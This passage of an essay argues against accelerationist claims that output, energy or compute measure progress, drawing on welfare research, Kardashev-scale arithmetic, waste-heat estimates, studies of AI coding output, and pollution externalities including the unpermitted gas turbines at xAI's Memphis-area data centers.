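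Jones and Klenow's 2016 appendix to *Beyond GDP?* lists what their welfare measure omits, including illness short of death, crime and the natural environment. The measure also applies a single set of preferences to everyone. A table in the appendix shows how much the results depend on the value placed on life. By their formula, the remaining life of a 40-year-old is worth $5.9 million in the United States but about $10,000 in Malawi, because people in Malawi consume so little. When they instead use the American value for the years of life that Malawians lose, the welfare gap between the two countries grows from about 100-fold to about 800-fold.

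### Growth in income and growth in welfare

Accelerationists propose to speed up growth, so changes over time are more relevant to their case than levels. In the nine countries for which Jones and Klenow had repeated household surveys, the growth rates of income and welfare have a correlation of 0.97. In the seven countries with data going back to the 1980s or early 1990s, welfare grew by an average of 3.1 percent a year and income by 2.1 percent. Rising life expectancy accounts for the difference.

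That correlation supports the case for growth, but it depends heavily on Russia, where income grew by more than 9 percent a year between 1998 and 2007. Among the other eight countries, the correlation is about 0.87. The typical gap between income growth and welfare growth is about one percentage point, nearly half of typical income growth. In the rougher data from 1980 to 2007, Japan and the United States had almost the same income growth, but welfare grew by 4.0 percent a year in Japan and 3.1 percent in the United States. Over the same period, Botswana's income grew by 6.3 percent a year, among the fastest rates in the world, while its welfare grew by 2.9 percent.

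Longer lives thus supply much of the good news, which raises the question of whether growth lengthened them.

### Where longer lives came from

In 1975, the demographer Samuel Preston plotted life expectancy against national income per head for countries in different decades. Within each decade, life expectancy rises steeply with income among poor countries and slowly among rich ones. *Patterns in the relationship between life expectancy and gross domestic product* describes the curve as nearly logarithmic. The whole curve also moves up from one decade to the next, so people in countries at the same income level live longer than before.

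Preston used this to estimate how much of the gain came from income. A country that gets richer should move along the curve, and any further gain must have another source. According to AcaWiki's *Contribution of Economic Factors to Declines in Mortality during the Twentieth Century*, he credited income growth with only 10 to 25 percent of the world's gain in life expectancy between the 1930s and the 1960s. He attributed the rest mainly to public health and medical technology.

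Better schooling or food might have explained part of the shift, so Preston later added literacy and calorie supply to the comparison. *Mortality and development revisited* reports that poorer countries still gained 8.8 years of life expectancy between 1940 and 1970 that income, literacy and calorie supply did not explain. Literacy did matter, and the demographers Wolfgang Lutz and Endale Kebede argue in *Education and Health* (2018) that schooling deserves much of the credit that later writers gave to income. They point out that Preston called the curve an association and was careful not to claim that higher income caused longer lives.

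Income and life expectancy have also moved separately for long periods. *Health income and the Preston Curve* (2022) finds that life expectancy kept rising between 1920 and 1970, even though average incomes stagnated or fell in many countries for part of that time. *The rising income gradient in life expectancy in Sweden over six decades* finds that the curve relating life expectancy to income is nearly flat among well-off Swedes but has kept moving up since the 1960s, especially for men.

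An accelerationist can reasonably reply to Preston that vaccines and antibiotics are technology, and that rich economies developed most of them. Health gains that seem unrelated to growth within a single poor country may therefore be a product of growth elsewhere. This is a better argument for technology than for using output as a target. In the countries that received the vaccines, people lived longer without their economies having to grow much, so anyone tracking output there would have missed most of the improvement. Some of the gain also came from clean water and public health campaigns, which governments ran and markets alone had not supplied.

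The economist Lant Pritchett makes a stronger claim for growth. In *Wealthier is Healthier* (1996), he and Lawrence Summers tried to isolate the effect of income on health by studying income changes that better health was unlikely to have caused, such as those from shifts in export prices. They concluded that slow growth in developing countries during the 1980s had caused more than half a million child deaths in 1990 alone. In *Economic growth is enough and only economic growth is enough* (2022), Pritchett and Addison Lewis compare output per head with an index of basic needs such as nutrition, schooling and sanitation. Countries with high output reliably meet these needs, while those with low output fall short of that standard. Cutler, Deaton and Lleras-Muney (2006) also found a strong correlation between average health and income outside the rich countries.

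Preston and Pritchett can both be right. Growth may be enough to meet basic needs even if cheap medicine brought most of the past gains in lifespan, because a rich country can buy the available medicine. Better government may deserve some of the credit too, but Pritchett has the better case on whether Malawi should want to be much richer. His argument has little bearing on countries that met these needs decades ago.

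In the United States, life expectancy fell from 78.9 years in 2014 to 78.6 in 2017, while real GDP rose every year. The economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton drew attention to deaths from drug overdoses, suicide and alcohol, which they called deaths of despair. Progress against heart disease had also stalled. Life expectancy fell much further in the COVID-19 pandemic, but GDP also fell in 2020, so that drop is a poor example of growth without welfare.

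The earlier fall in life expectancy shows that growth in a rich country doesn't guarantee longer lives. But average welfare would still have risen on Jones and Klenow's measure. They value France's 2.7 extra years of life at about 15 percent of consumption, so a loss of 0.3 years is worth a little under 2 percent, while real GDP per head rose by about 5 percent over the same three years. The gains and losses went largely to different people, which an average doesn't show.

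### What a doubling is worth

Jones and Klenow assume that welfare rises with the logarithm of consumption. Preston's curve has roughly that shape, and so does the relation between income and life satisfaction that Rudolf and Florence report. In symbols, if W is welfare, Y is income, and a and b are constants, then

W = a + b·log Y

Each doubling of income adds b·log 2 to welfare, so going from $1,000 to $2,000 a year adds as much as going from $50,000 to $100,000, though the second step takes fifty times as much money. An extra $1,000 a year raises welfare about 35 times as much for someone with an income of $1,000 as for someone with an income of $50,000.

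The logarithmic relationship partly supports accelerationists. A logarithm has no upper limit, so each further doubling of output would keep raising welfare, and 3 percent growth would always be better than 2 percent. But each doubling requires twice as much additional output as the one before, for the same gain in welfare. An economy growing at a constant percentage rate therefore improves lives at a constant pace, while its output, and perhaps its pollution, grows exponentially.

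How much growth raises welfare also depends heavily on who gets the money. Suppose welfare rises with the logarithm of income, and an economy of two people, with incomes of $10,000 and $100,000, grows by $10,000. The poorer person's income would double if she got it all, while the richer person's would rise by only a tenth if he did, and the welfare gain would be about a seventh as large. Under this relation, growth tracks welfare well only as long as the shares of income going to rich and poor stay fairly steady.

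### Whether countries get happier as they get richer

Life expectancy doesn't measure how people feel. In *Does Economic Growth Improve the Human Lot?* (1974), the economist Richard Easterlin found that richer Americans were happier than poorer ones, but that Americans as a whole hadn't become steadily happier as the country grew richer after 1946. He proposed that people judge their incomes against their neighbors', so a raise for everyone leaves most of them feeling no better off.

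Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers disputed Easterlin's conclusion in *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being* (2008). With data from many more countries, they found that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income by about the same amount within countries as between them. They also found gains over time. Japan had seemed to support Easterlin, but its survey questions had changed over the years, and satisfaction rose during periods when the wording stayed the same. Stevenson and Wolfers did agree that the United States had grown richer without growing happier.

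Easterlin and Kelsey O'Connor replied in *The Easterlin Paradox* (2020) that their critics had confused short-term fluctuations with long-term trends. People feel worse in recessions and better in recoveries, so happiness and income move together over a few years. Over longer periods, Easterlin and O'Connor find no significant relation between the growth rates of the two. Their critics have difficulty explaining China, where Easterlin and colleagues found in 2012 that consumption per head had risen about fourfold in two decades, while life satisfaction had fallen and then recovered, ending no higher than it began. To explain this, they pointed to unemployment and the loss of guaranteed jobs and benefits.

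The absence of a significant relation is weaker evidence against a link between growth and welfare than it seems. Suppose each doubling of income adds half a point on a scale from 0 to 10. After ten years, people in a country growing at 3 percent a year would have gained only about 0.14 points more than people in a country growing at 1 percent. A recession or a reworded survey question could easily hide a difference that small. But China grew fast enough that the same relation predicts a gain of a full point, so a small expected effect can't explain why the gain is missing there.

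Easterlin's comparison theory is incomplete, because people in rich countries report much higher satisfaction than people in poor ones, and few of them regularly compare themselves with people in poor countries. But China and the United States both had decades of growth with little or no visible gain in reported life satisfaction. Anyone who expects growth to raise happiness has to explain what else is needed, and job security seems a likely candidate.

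Researchers have come closer to agreement about how individuals' happiness varies with income. Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported in 2010 that everyday happiness among Americans stopped rising once income reached about $75,000. Matthew Killingsworth, who prompted people by phone to report how they felt at random moments, found in 2021 that it kept rising past that level. Killingsworth and Kahneman then reanalyzed his data together, with Barbara Mellers as a go-between. *Income and emotional well-being* (2023) reports that happiness levels off at around $100,000 only among the least happy people. For most others it keeps rising with the logarithm of income, and in the happiest group it rises faster still. Beyond $100,000, more money may do little to relieve misery caused by grief or depression.

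The data refute the popular idea that nobody gains from earning more than $75,000. They don't settle the dispute with Easterlin, because they compare richer and poorer Americans at one time. The richer ones may be happier partly because they have more than others, and growth can't give everyone that advantage.

### What a correlation of 0.98 allows

Although the correlation between income and welfare across countries is 0.98, an estimate of a country's welfare based on its income is typically off by about a third. Income alone is a good guide to which of two countries has higher welfare when one is ten times as rich as the other, but when the gap is only 20 percent, differences in life expectancy and working hours could reverse the ranking.

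Most policy choices resemble her second case. Few policies change output by more than a few percent, and many also change other things people care about. *Growth and well-being*, Microeconomic Insights' summary of Jones and Klenow's work, gives the example of looser safety and environmental rules, which might raise GDP but lower welfare by damaging people's health. A country that made this trade would barely move on a graph where incomes differ by a factor of 64, so the correlation would remain about as strong.

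A correlation across countries also can't show the effect of anything that changes welfare equally in all of them. Jones and Klenow score every country relative to the United States in the same year. If some worldwide harm cut everyone's welfare by a fifth, every country's score would stay the same, and so would the 0.98 correlation. To find out whether the world's growth has made its people better off, we have to follow them over time, as Preston and Easterlin did. The record over time is good for health and mixed for happiness.

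## Energy and compute as measures of progress

Nearly all of this evidence measures growth by income or output. Verdon would rather measure it by energy. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that energy "cannot be gamed", though in the same sentence he softened this to "not many ways to game it".

He has a point about the shifting value of currency. Statisticians adjust GDP for inflation, but they have to decide how much of a new phone's price reflects better quality, and they can reasonably disagree. A joule is the same every year, but national energy totals still depend on conventions. A coal plant turns only about a third of its fuel's energy into electricity, while a wind turbine burns no fuel. A country that replaces coal with wind can therefore report a much lower energy total for the same electricity, unless its statisticians count the coal energy that the turbines replaced, as some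 do.

### Hard to fake and easy to waste

Verdon's claim is plausible if it means that governments can't easily report energy that nobody used, but not if it means that people can't easily use energy without doing any good. Fuel passes through ports, pipelines and power stations, and the buyer and the seller both keep records. A government that exaggerates its GDP growth by a third, as Martinez estimates autocracies do, would probably have more trouble doing the same with oil imports.

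It is easy to use energy without doing any good. A 100-megawatt data center that multiplied random numbers all day and deleted the answers would use about as much energy in a year as 11,000 Americans use for everything. Its meters would record that use accurately even though the data center produced only heat.

Bitcoin comes fairly close to this in practice. Its miners compete to guess numbers, and the winner adds the next block of transactions to the record. The software adjusts the difficulty so that a new block arrives about every ten minutes, however much computing power the miners use. If they all doubled their electricity use, the network would handle no more payments. It would be harder to attack, which has some value, but the added security would hardly make the network twice as valuable.

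Measures of energy use can also count energy that makes nobody better off. Oil companies burn off, or flare, more than 100 billion cubic meters of unwanted gas a year, often because a well has no pipeline to carry it away. A physicist who measures how much free energy people turn into heat would count the flares, while energy statisticians usually leave them out. But the statisticians would count the gas if a company ran it through a generator and used the electricity to heat the desert air, though this would help people no more than flaring does.

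Verdon could reply, as he also told Fridman, that companies and consumers won't put capital into things that have negative utility to them. Energy costs money, so people who buy it usually want something from it. This probably explains much of the link between energy and welfare, but the reasoning holds only when buyers spend their own money on their own ends. An official with a quota for energy use could meet it by running heaters in the desert, which would benefit no one. And if energy is a good measure because people choose to pay for it, it shares some of GDP's faults. For example, both can rise when people have to replace a thousand roofs after a storm, even though the work only restores what they had.

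Some improvements also reduce energy use, so they look like losses when energy is the measure of progress. A household that replaces a 60-watt bulb with a 9-watt LED gets the same light for about a seventh of the energy. Stanford University's *Stanford study finds high energy use provides little benefit for health* (2022) reports that American energy use per head has fallen slightly since the late 1970s, largely because of better efficiency. By this measure, Americans have made no progress in four decades. Andreessen wants energy use to rise without limit, but he also approvingly quotes the designer Buckminster Fuller, who said that technology lets people do more and more with less and less.

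Verdon's later formula, watts multiplied by the intelligence obtained from each watt, would count gains in efficiency as progress. But it requires a definition of intelligence and a way to measure it, which makes it less objective than measuring energy alone.

### Where the world stands on the Kardashev scale

The astronomer Carl Sagan turned the Kardashev scale's three types into a continuous score:

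K = (log₁₀ P − 6)/10

P is the power a civilization uses, in watts. By this formula, a Type I civilization uses 10¹⁶ watts, a Type II civilization 10²⁶ and a Type III civilization 10³⁶.

In 2018 the average person used 79 gigajoules of energy, according to Stanford University, which is equivalent to a constant 2,500 watts or so. For 7.6 billion people this comes to 1.9 × 10¹³ watts. Its logarithm is about 13.3, so K was about 0.73. K has barely moved since, because doubling power use adds only 0.03. Reaching 1 would require about 500 times as much power, which would take a little over 300 years at 2 percent annual growth.

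Even this scale's threshold for Type I isn't fully settled. Verdon sets it at the sunlight that reaches Earth, about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts. That is 17 times Sagan's figure, and would be 1.12 by Sagan's formula.

A more serious defect of the score as a measure of progress is that P is total power use, regardless of how many people share it. Eight billion people using 2,400 watts each have the same K as 80 million people using 240,000 watts each, or as machines using 19 terawatts with no people alive. If the population doubled and everyone lived exactly as before, K would rise by 0.03. The formula resembles the logarithmic relation between income and welfare, but that relation uses income per person.

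### A tendency in nature

Verdon's other reason for preferring energy comes from England's dissipative adaptation, which builds on a result about heat. For a small physical process in surroundings at temperature T,

probability of the process / probability of its exact reverse = e^(Q/kT)

Q is the heat the process gives off, and k is a constant that converts temperature into energy. A process that gives off a lot of heat is therefore very unlikely to run backward.

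England proposes that matter under a steady source of energy, such as sunlight, can drift into arrangements that were good at absorbing energy from that source. Some of these might look well designed even though nobody designed them. Something similar happens when a tray of marbles divided by ridges of different heights is shaken. A marble needs a hard push to get over a high ridge, and it loses that energy as heat when it lands, so it seldom gets back. After a while, many marbles may end up in places that took a lot of energy to reach.

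The formula compares how likely a process is with how likely its reverse is. It doesn't rank two different futures, because the chance of reaching each one also depends on the obstacles in the way. A haystack would give off a lot of heat if it burned, yet it can sit in a barn for years without catching fire. The formula therefore doesn't support the conclusion in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* that the universe "exponentially favors" futures that capture more energy.

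The amount of heat released also doesn't distinguish good futures from bad ones. A liter of gasoline releases about 33 megajoules whether it fuels an ambulance or an arsonist's fire. Verdon can reply that the arsonist's fire soon goes out, while the ambulance helps maintain a civilization that will capture energy for centuries. That is true, but it means he judges fires by their later effects, and a civilization could last for centuries while treating most of its people badly.

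### How much energy a good life takes

Rob Jackson, an earth scientist at Stanford, and his colleagues tried to find the point at which more energy stops improving people's lives. In *Human well-being and per capita energy use* (2022), they compared energy use in 140 countries from 1971 to 2018 with nine measures of well-being, including life expectancy, infant mortality, happiness, food supply and sanitation. For each measure, they looked at the best performance countries achieved at each level of energy use.

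On eight of the nine measures, the best performance rises steeply and then levels off somewhere between 10 and 75 gigajoules per person a year, and on five of those it levels off by 30. Air quality, the ninth, keeps improving up to 125 gigajoules, about what Denmark uses per person. The average American uses 284. Jackson and his colleagues conclude that if the energy the world already uses were shared equally, everyone could in principle reach at least 95 percent of the best performance on every measure, provided nothing else held them back.

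Bangladesh, Cuba and Sri Lanka are among the ten countries that do best for the energy they use, along with Norway, Finland and Denmark, but other countries can't match their results just by using the same amount of energy. The study looks at the best performers, so it shows what is possible at 75 gigajoules, and a typical country at that level may do much worse. It can therefore be consistent with the strong correlation that Rudolf and Florence found across all countries, including those that get little out of their energy.

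An accelerationist can object that these measures had to level off. No more than 100 percent of people can have a toilet, and infant mortality can't fall below zero. The United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines health, schooling and income, is also capped. Each country gets a score between 0 and 1, as Visualizing Energy's *Does more energy use increase the level of human development?* explains. *Understanding the role of energy consumption in human development* (2008) found that the index rises with energy use across 120 nations and then flattens, but the maximum score of 1 almost guaranteed a curve like that.

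The objection that welfare measures level off because they are near their limits holds for sanitation and infant mortality. It is weaker for happiness, because no country's average is close to the top of the scale, so the countries that use the most energy could have scored higher than the rest, but they didn't. It is also weak for American life expectancy. Americans live several years less than the Japanese, who use about half as much energy per person, so a limit on the measure doesn't explain why American lives are shorter.

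Changes over time also suggest that energy was less important than it looks. Growing energy use played no significant role in the rise of life expectancy in 70 countries over four decades, according to a University of Leeds-led study reported by SciTechDaily. At any one time, people do live longer in countries that use more energy, as they do in countries with higher incomes. But people have been getting more out of the same amount of energy. *Across a Moving Threshold* (Steinberger and Roberts, 2009) describes a steady shift in the relation between energy and human development. A chart from the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, shows that the energy needed for a given level of development fell further between 2012 and 2017, and attributes the fall to better efficiency.

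Accelerationists could also say that the surveys cover today's goods, while abundant energy would bring goods that nobody has thought of yet. The blog post *Energy is overrated* describes an energy policy expert who, when asked for an example, suggested replacing septic tanks with a system that turns wastewater into plasma. The post presents this as a weak example, and argues that energy is a small part of the cost of food, films, concerts and most other things people want. Even for airlines, fuel is only about 20 to 30 percent of operating costs, so free fuel might cut a $300 ticket to between $210 and $240. The post suggests that effort, housing and good institutions are in shorter supply than energy.

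Most people spend only a small part of their income on energy, which is a good reason to think that making it somewhat cheaper would do little for their welfare. But this doesn't show that energy itself matters little, since people also spend little on water and depend on it. We also can't infer much from today's energy bills about what people would do with a thousand times as much energy.

### The thousandfold increase

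Andreessen proposes that everyone in the world first use as much energy as "we" do, by which he presumably means Americans. Then "we" should use 1,000 times as much, and then so should everyone else. An American uses 284 gigajoules a year, or about 9,000 watts on average, so each person would end up using nine megawatts, enough to run 6,000 electric heaters continuously.

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. The table shows how much heat each step would produce. It uses Stanford University's figures for energy per person, Stanford's projection of 8.5 billion people in 2030, and an American population of 340 million. Earth absorbs about 122,000 terawatts of sunlight, or about 240 watts per square meter averaged over its whole surface.

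| | Total power (terawatts) | Share of absorbed sunlight | Heat per square meter (watts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| World in 2018 | 19 | 0.016% | 0.04 |
| Everyone at the American level | 76 | 0.06% | 0.15 |
| Americans at 1,000 times that level | 3,100 | 2.6% | 6 |
| Everyone at 1,000 times that level | 76,000 | 63% | 150 |

For comparison, people have so far changed the planet's heat balance by about 3 watts per square meter, mostly by adding greenhouse gases to the air. Bringing everyone up to the American level would add only a twentieth of that in waste heat. Jackson opposes this first step because, he says, the materials and land it would take could have catastrophic consequences, even with renewable energy. He may be right, but better technology could reduce the materials and land needed, whereas it can't eliminate the waste heat.

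If Americans alone took the second step, the waste heat would be twice the present human effect on the climate. At the third step, the planet would have to radiate 63 percent more heat than it does now. The heat a body radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so Earth's would have to rise by about 13 percent, or a little over 30°C, before counting changes in clouds, ice or water vapor. That much warming would make most of the planet uninhabitable.

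Clean energy wouldn't prevent this. Andreessen calls nuclear fission a "silver bullet" because it is free of emissions, and expects fusion to be another, but both release heat that would otherwise have stayed in atoms. Solar panels add much less heat because they mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway. But even if panels covered all land and sea and turned a quarter of the sunlight into electricity, they would supply less than a third of the power required.

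The manifesto gives no date for "1,000x", which may just be a slogan. At 2 percent growth a year, the world would take about 420 years to get there. At 10 percent it would take less than 90, so the faster growth that accelerationists want would make the heat a problem for people born today. The population of 50 billion that Andreessen hopes for would make it worse. At nine megawatts each, they would use more than three times the power Earth absorbs from sunlight.

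Accelerationists' answer is to expand beyond Earth. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* says that "most free energy lies outwards", beyond both the planet and the solar system. Andreessen expects people to settle other planets, and Verdon told Fridman that Jeff Bezos's idea of moving industry off Earth was brilliant. The physics allows this, since the Sun gives off about five billion times as much power as the thousandfold plan needs, and machines in space can radiate their heat away without warming Earth.

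But then the energy would no longer be where the people are. If most people stayed on Earth, they couldn't each use nine megawatts there, whatever the source, because the heat released would make the planet too hot. They would have to benefit through products or information sent down from space. That might be worth a great deal to them, but it would be very different from heating a cold house or lighting a clinic, which is how energy has mostly helped people so far.

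### Compute

Compute has the same basic weakness as energy, since it measures what goes into a machine. It is also less well defined. A chip can perform more operations a second on less precise numbers, so a developer can raise the count by rounding more. Programmers also keep finding ways to get the same result from fewer operations. The value of an operation varies enormously. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, has been very useful to biologists and took far less computing to train than the leading chatbots. The count also includes every operation in failed training runs, even when developers discard the results.

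Compute has grown much faster than output or energy. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the computation used to train the leading AI models was growing four- to fivefold a year. The International Energy Agency put the electricity use of all data centers at about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, roughly 1.5 percent of the world's total, and growing by about 12 percent a year. These rates shouldn't be expected to match, because leading training runs are a small part of what data centers do. But for an accelerationist who wants both compute and energy use to grow, growth on one measure barely shows on the other. Doubling the electricity use of every data center in the world would raise K by about 0.0001.

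More compute has helped make AI systems more capable. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, look at the length of software tasks that the best AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take people. This length has doubled about every 129 days since 2023, which is about a sevenfold increase each year. Compute isn't the only cause, but an accelerationist can fairly say AI systems are getting better at tasks people want done.

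Software is a good place to see whether this leads to more useful products, because programmers took up AI early and their work leaves records at every stage. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. They studied three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the programmer types; agents that work alongside the programmer; and agents that carry out a task on their own. These are their estimates for a developer who adopts all three:

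| Stage of work | Output (before adoption = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished versions | 1.3 |

AI appears to have raised output by 180 percent when measured by commits, but by 30 percent when measured by releases. AI's wordiness alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Agents write long-winded code, which inflates the number of lines, but the gains also shrink from stage to stage with autocomplete, where the programmer accepts or rejects each suggestion. However, the figure for releases leaves out any contribution from agents that work on their own, because they can't release software themselves.

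Demirer and colleagues explain the decline by the work that people still do at each stage, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to publish. They estimate that human effort and the AI's output are poor substitutes for each other. On their estimates, if the work arriving at a stage is multiplied by x and people put in no more effort there, the work leaving it is multiplied by about

(0.75·x⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

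This comes to about 1.5 if x is 3.3, and only about 1.6 if x is infinite. There are five such steps between a line of code and a release, so a tool that only wrote unlimited code would raise releases by about 9 percent.

Demirer and colleagues call this model highly stylized. Newer agents already do better than it predicts because they also prepare changes for review. As AI takes over more of the later stages, the gap between code and releases may shrink. But for now, measures of computing or coding greatly overstate how much more software people can use.

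New programs don't necessarily attract users either. Demirer and colleagues also tracked new applications in large online stores. The number of new apps has risen since the middle of 2025, sharply in Apple's App Store and in Google's store for browser extensions. But total use of new apps in the three months after launch didn't rise. They measured use by downloads for Android apps and browser extensions, and by the number of ratings for iPhone apps. A growing share of new apps had almost no users. The apps might be poor, or people might need more time to discover them, and the data aren't yet enough to tell which.

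App stores also miss the software that companies write for themselves, such as a tool for sorting invoices that a clerk builds with an agent. AI may be most useful for this kind of software. Malo and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026 in which 32 percent of respondents said their organization had passed up at least one software purchase because it could build what it needed with coding agents. This could be a real gain that neither releases nor downloads would record. But nobody has checked how much money those organizations saved or whether the tools work reliably, and over the same period purchased software took a larger share of American investment.

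Chatbots are better evidence that compute does people some good. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' estimate of the average value per user rose by 27 percent between July 2025 and March 2026. If training compute was still growing at Epoch AI's rate, it would have reached at least two and a half times its starting level over those eight months. Using compute to measure users' gain would therefore have greatly overestimated it.

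## Harms that prices leave out

Estimates of what chatbots are worth count only their users and leave out everyone else they affect, such as a family living beside a power plant that runs the chatbots. Economists call an effect on outsiders an externality if the price doesn't reflect it. Some externalities are good, as when one person's vaccination protects her neighbors, but harmful ones can make output and welfare move in opposite directions.

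Suppose a potter fires a garden statue in a coal kiln and sells it for $80. Her clay, coal and time cost her $70, and the buyer would have paid up to $100, so she gains $10 and the buyer gains $20. The smoke makes her neighbors cough, and they would have paid $50 between them to avoid it. The sale adds $80 to GDP but leaves the potter, buyer and neighbors $20 worse off in total. If part of the neighbors' loss is $15 spent on cough medicine, GDP rises by that $15 as well.

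Andreessen's point that buyer and seller both gain holds for the potter and her customer, but the neighbors had no say in the sale.

The usual remedy, which the economist Arthur Pigou proposed in 1920, is to charge polluters for the harm they do. If the potter owed $50 for the smoke, the statue would cost her $120, more than the buyer would pay, so she wouldn't make it. But if a filter costing $15 per statue removed the smoke, she would fit one, and the sale would go ahead with a total gain of $15. The neighbors could also split the cost of the filter. That might work on a small street, but smoke from a power plant reaches millions of people, and each of them would rather let the others pay.

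### Air pollution in the national accounts

GDP already reflects some of the damage from pollution. When smoke ruins a farmer's berries, GDP falls because there are fewer berries to sell. But most of the damage from air pollution is to health, and smoke that kills a retired man has almost no effect on GDP. *Environmental Accounting for Pollution in the United States Economy* (Muller, Mendelsohn and Nordhaus, 2011) estimated the damage that GDP leaves out for every American industry in 2002.

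1. They took the Environmental Protection Agency's inventory of six pollutants, including sulfur dioxide and fine particles, from about 10,000 sources.
2. They used a model of winds and atmospheric chemistry to work out the concentration of each pollutant in each county. Sulfur dioxide, for example, partly turns into fine particles as it drifts.
3. They combined the concentrations with the number of people of each age in the county, and used medical studies to estimate how many would die early or fall ill. They also estimated damage to crops, timber, buildings and views.
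4. They put a money value on the deaths, starting from $6 million for an average worker. This works out at about $265,000 for each remaining year of a 35-year-old man's life, so the death of an older person costs less.
5. They added one ton of one pollutant at one source, ran the model again, and recorded how much the total damage rose. After 60,000 such calculations they had a damage per ton for each pollutant at each source, which they multiplied by the tons emitted.

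They then compared each industry's damage with its value added, which is what its output sells for minus the cost of what it buys from other industries. The value added by all industries sums to GDP. In seven industries, the damage was clearly larger than the value added.

| Industry | Damage ($ billion) | Damage per dollar of value added | Range under other assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid waste combustion | 4.9 | 6.72 | 2.31–16.75 |
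| Oil-fired power | 1.8 | 5.13 | 1.77–13.06 |
| Sewage treatment | 2.1 | 4.69 | 1.64–12.09 |
| Coal-fired power | 53.4 | 2.20 | 0.78–5.63 |
| Stone quarrying | 0.5 | 1.89 | 0.76–4.47 |
| Marinas | 2.2 | 1.51 | 0.53–3.84 |
| Other petroleum and coal products | 0.7 | 1.35 | 0.48–3.34 |

The low end of each range values a worker's life at $2 million, and the high end values every death at $6 million regardless of age. These choices greatly change the totals but barely change which industries look worst. Early deaths make up about 94 percent of the damage from coal plants.

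Air pollution from all industries caused $184 billion in damage. Finance, education and most other services caused almost none of it. Conversable Economist's *Costs of Air Pollution in the U.S* (2011) puts American GDP for the year studied at about $10.5 trillion, so the damage was a little under 2 percent of GDP. Air pollution therefore doesn't come close to canceling the benefits of American output as a whole, though the total leaves out water pollution, pollution from household cars and heating, and the effects of carbon dioxide on the climate.

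The American Economic Association's *Executive Summary* of the work explains that the ratios show emissions are too high. It warns against concluding from a ratio above one that the country would be better off without the industry. Sewage treatment, for example, is worth far more to people than the fees they pay, so a city that closed its sewage works to improve its air would be worse off. If firms had to pay for the damage, they would pollute less and probably produce somewhat less at higher prices.

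Muller later applied the method to 2005 and 2008. In a 2014 article in *Science*, he reported that subtracting pollution damage from output raises the estimate of American growth, because the damage was shrinking while output grew. Tschofen, Azevedo and Muller found in 2019 that damage from fine particles fell by about another 20 percent between 2008 and 2014. With respect to pollution, GDP growth in those years understated the improvement in people's lives.

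### What data centers do to the air

Han, Wu and colleagues (2024) make a similar calculation for data centers in *Health-Informed Computing*, first circulated as *The Unpaid Toll*. If data centers use 10 percent of a region's electricity, the researchers assign them 10 percent of the pollution from the region's power plants. They add the exhaust from diesel backup generators, assuming these emit a tenth of what their permits allow, and estimate the resulting illness and death with a model from the Environmental Protection Agency.

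By one estimate, if demand grows quickly, air pollution linked to American data centers would contribute to about 1,300 deaths and 600,000 cases of asthma symptoms in 2028. The cost would be more than $20 billion, about three times the cost in 2023. That averages roughly $150 per household, but in the worst-affected county it would be about seven times that. Some of the people who breathe the pollution live hundreds of miles from any data center.

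This method gives companies no credit for wind or solar power they buy to match their consumption, but a solar farm in Texas doesn't clean the air in Virginia. A stronger objection is that the method shares out average pollution, so it doesn't show how much a new data center adds. If the grid meets the extra demand with a new gas plant, the true harm is probably smaller than the estimate, but if a utility keeps an old coal plant open, the harm could be much larger. The projection also starts from emissions forecasts that account for regulations only up to May 2018. Han and colleagues call the result a first approximation and describe the national impact as modest.

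Even $20 billion is far below the $172 billion a year that Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate Americans gain from generative AI, and data centers have other uses too. On these figures, AI seems to do the country more good than harm. But a man with asthma who lives downwind and never uses a chatbot is harmed without getting the benefit, and the companies have little reason to reduce that harm while it costs them nothing.

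### The turbines at Memphis

Han and colleagues assumed that data centers get their electricity from the grid, because few had power plants of their own. In 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX, opened a data center called Colossus in a part of Memphis, Tennessee, that already had heavy industrial pollution. Instead of waiting for the grid, it ran as many as 35 gas turbines there without air permits. After lawyers for the NAACP, a civil rights organization, gave notice that they would sue, xAI removed all but 15 of the turbines and got a permit for those, according to Oil & Gas Watch.

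Researchers disagree about how much the Memphis turbines worsened the air. In *Air quality analysis reveals minimal changes after xAI data center opens*, Batbaatar and colleagues modeled the emissions the company reported and estimated that fine particles in two nearby neighborhoods would rise by about 1 percent. Satellite data showed no significant change. Another satellite analysis, by University of Tennessee researchers for TIME, found that average nitrogen dioxide levels had risen by 3 percent and peak levels right around the site by 79 percent.

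These findings are compatible because they concern different pollutants and places. The averages matter more for long-term health, and both are small. Peaks can set off asthma attacks, but they depend heavily on the weather, so the 79 percent is weak evidence about the turbines. Still, fine particles in the neighborhoods were already above the national limit, and no level is known to be harmless.

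xAI used turbines again for Colossus 2, with a power plant just over the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The NAACP sued in April 2026. Its complaint describes 27 turbines without permits, about half a mile from homes and a mile from an elementary school, as Jones (2026), in *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims*, reports. They could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. That is what the plaintiffs say the turbines have the potential to emit, and nobody has measured it. By July there were 59, according to IBTimes Australia's *xAI's Memphis Data Center Sparks Outrage Over Unpermitted Gas Turbines*.

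xAI's defense was that the turbines were "mobile", because each sat on a trailer, and so needed no permit. Mississippi's regulator had told the company the same thing. A federal judge rejected the argument on October 30, 2026, and let the case proceed, according to Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*. She had yet to decide whether to halt the turbines while it continues. The company said in August that it would replace them with a larger plant that has a permit, which Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* (2026) says could take at least a year.

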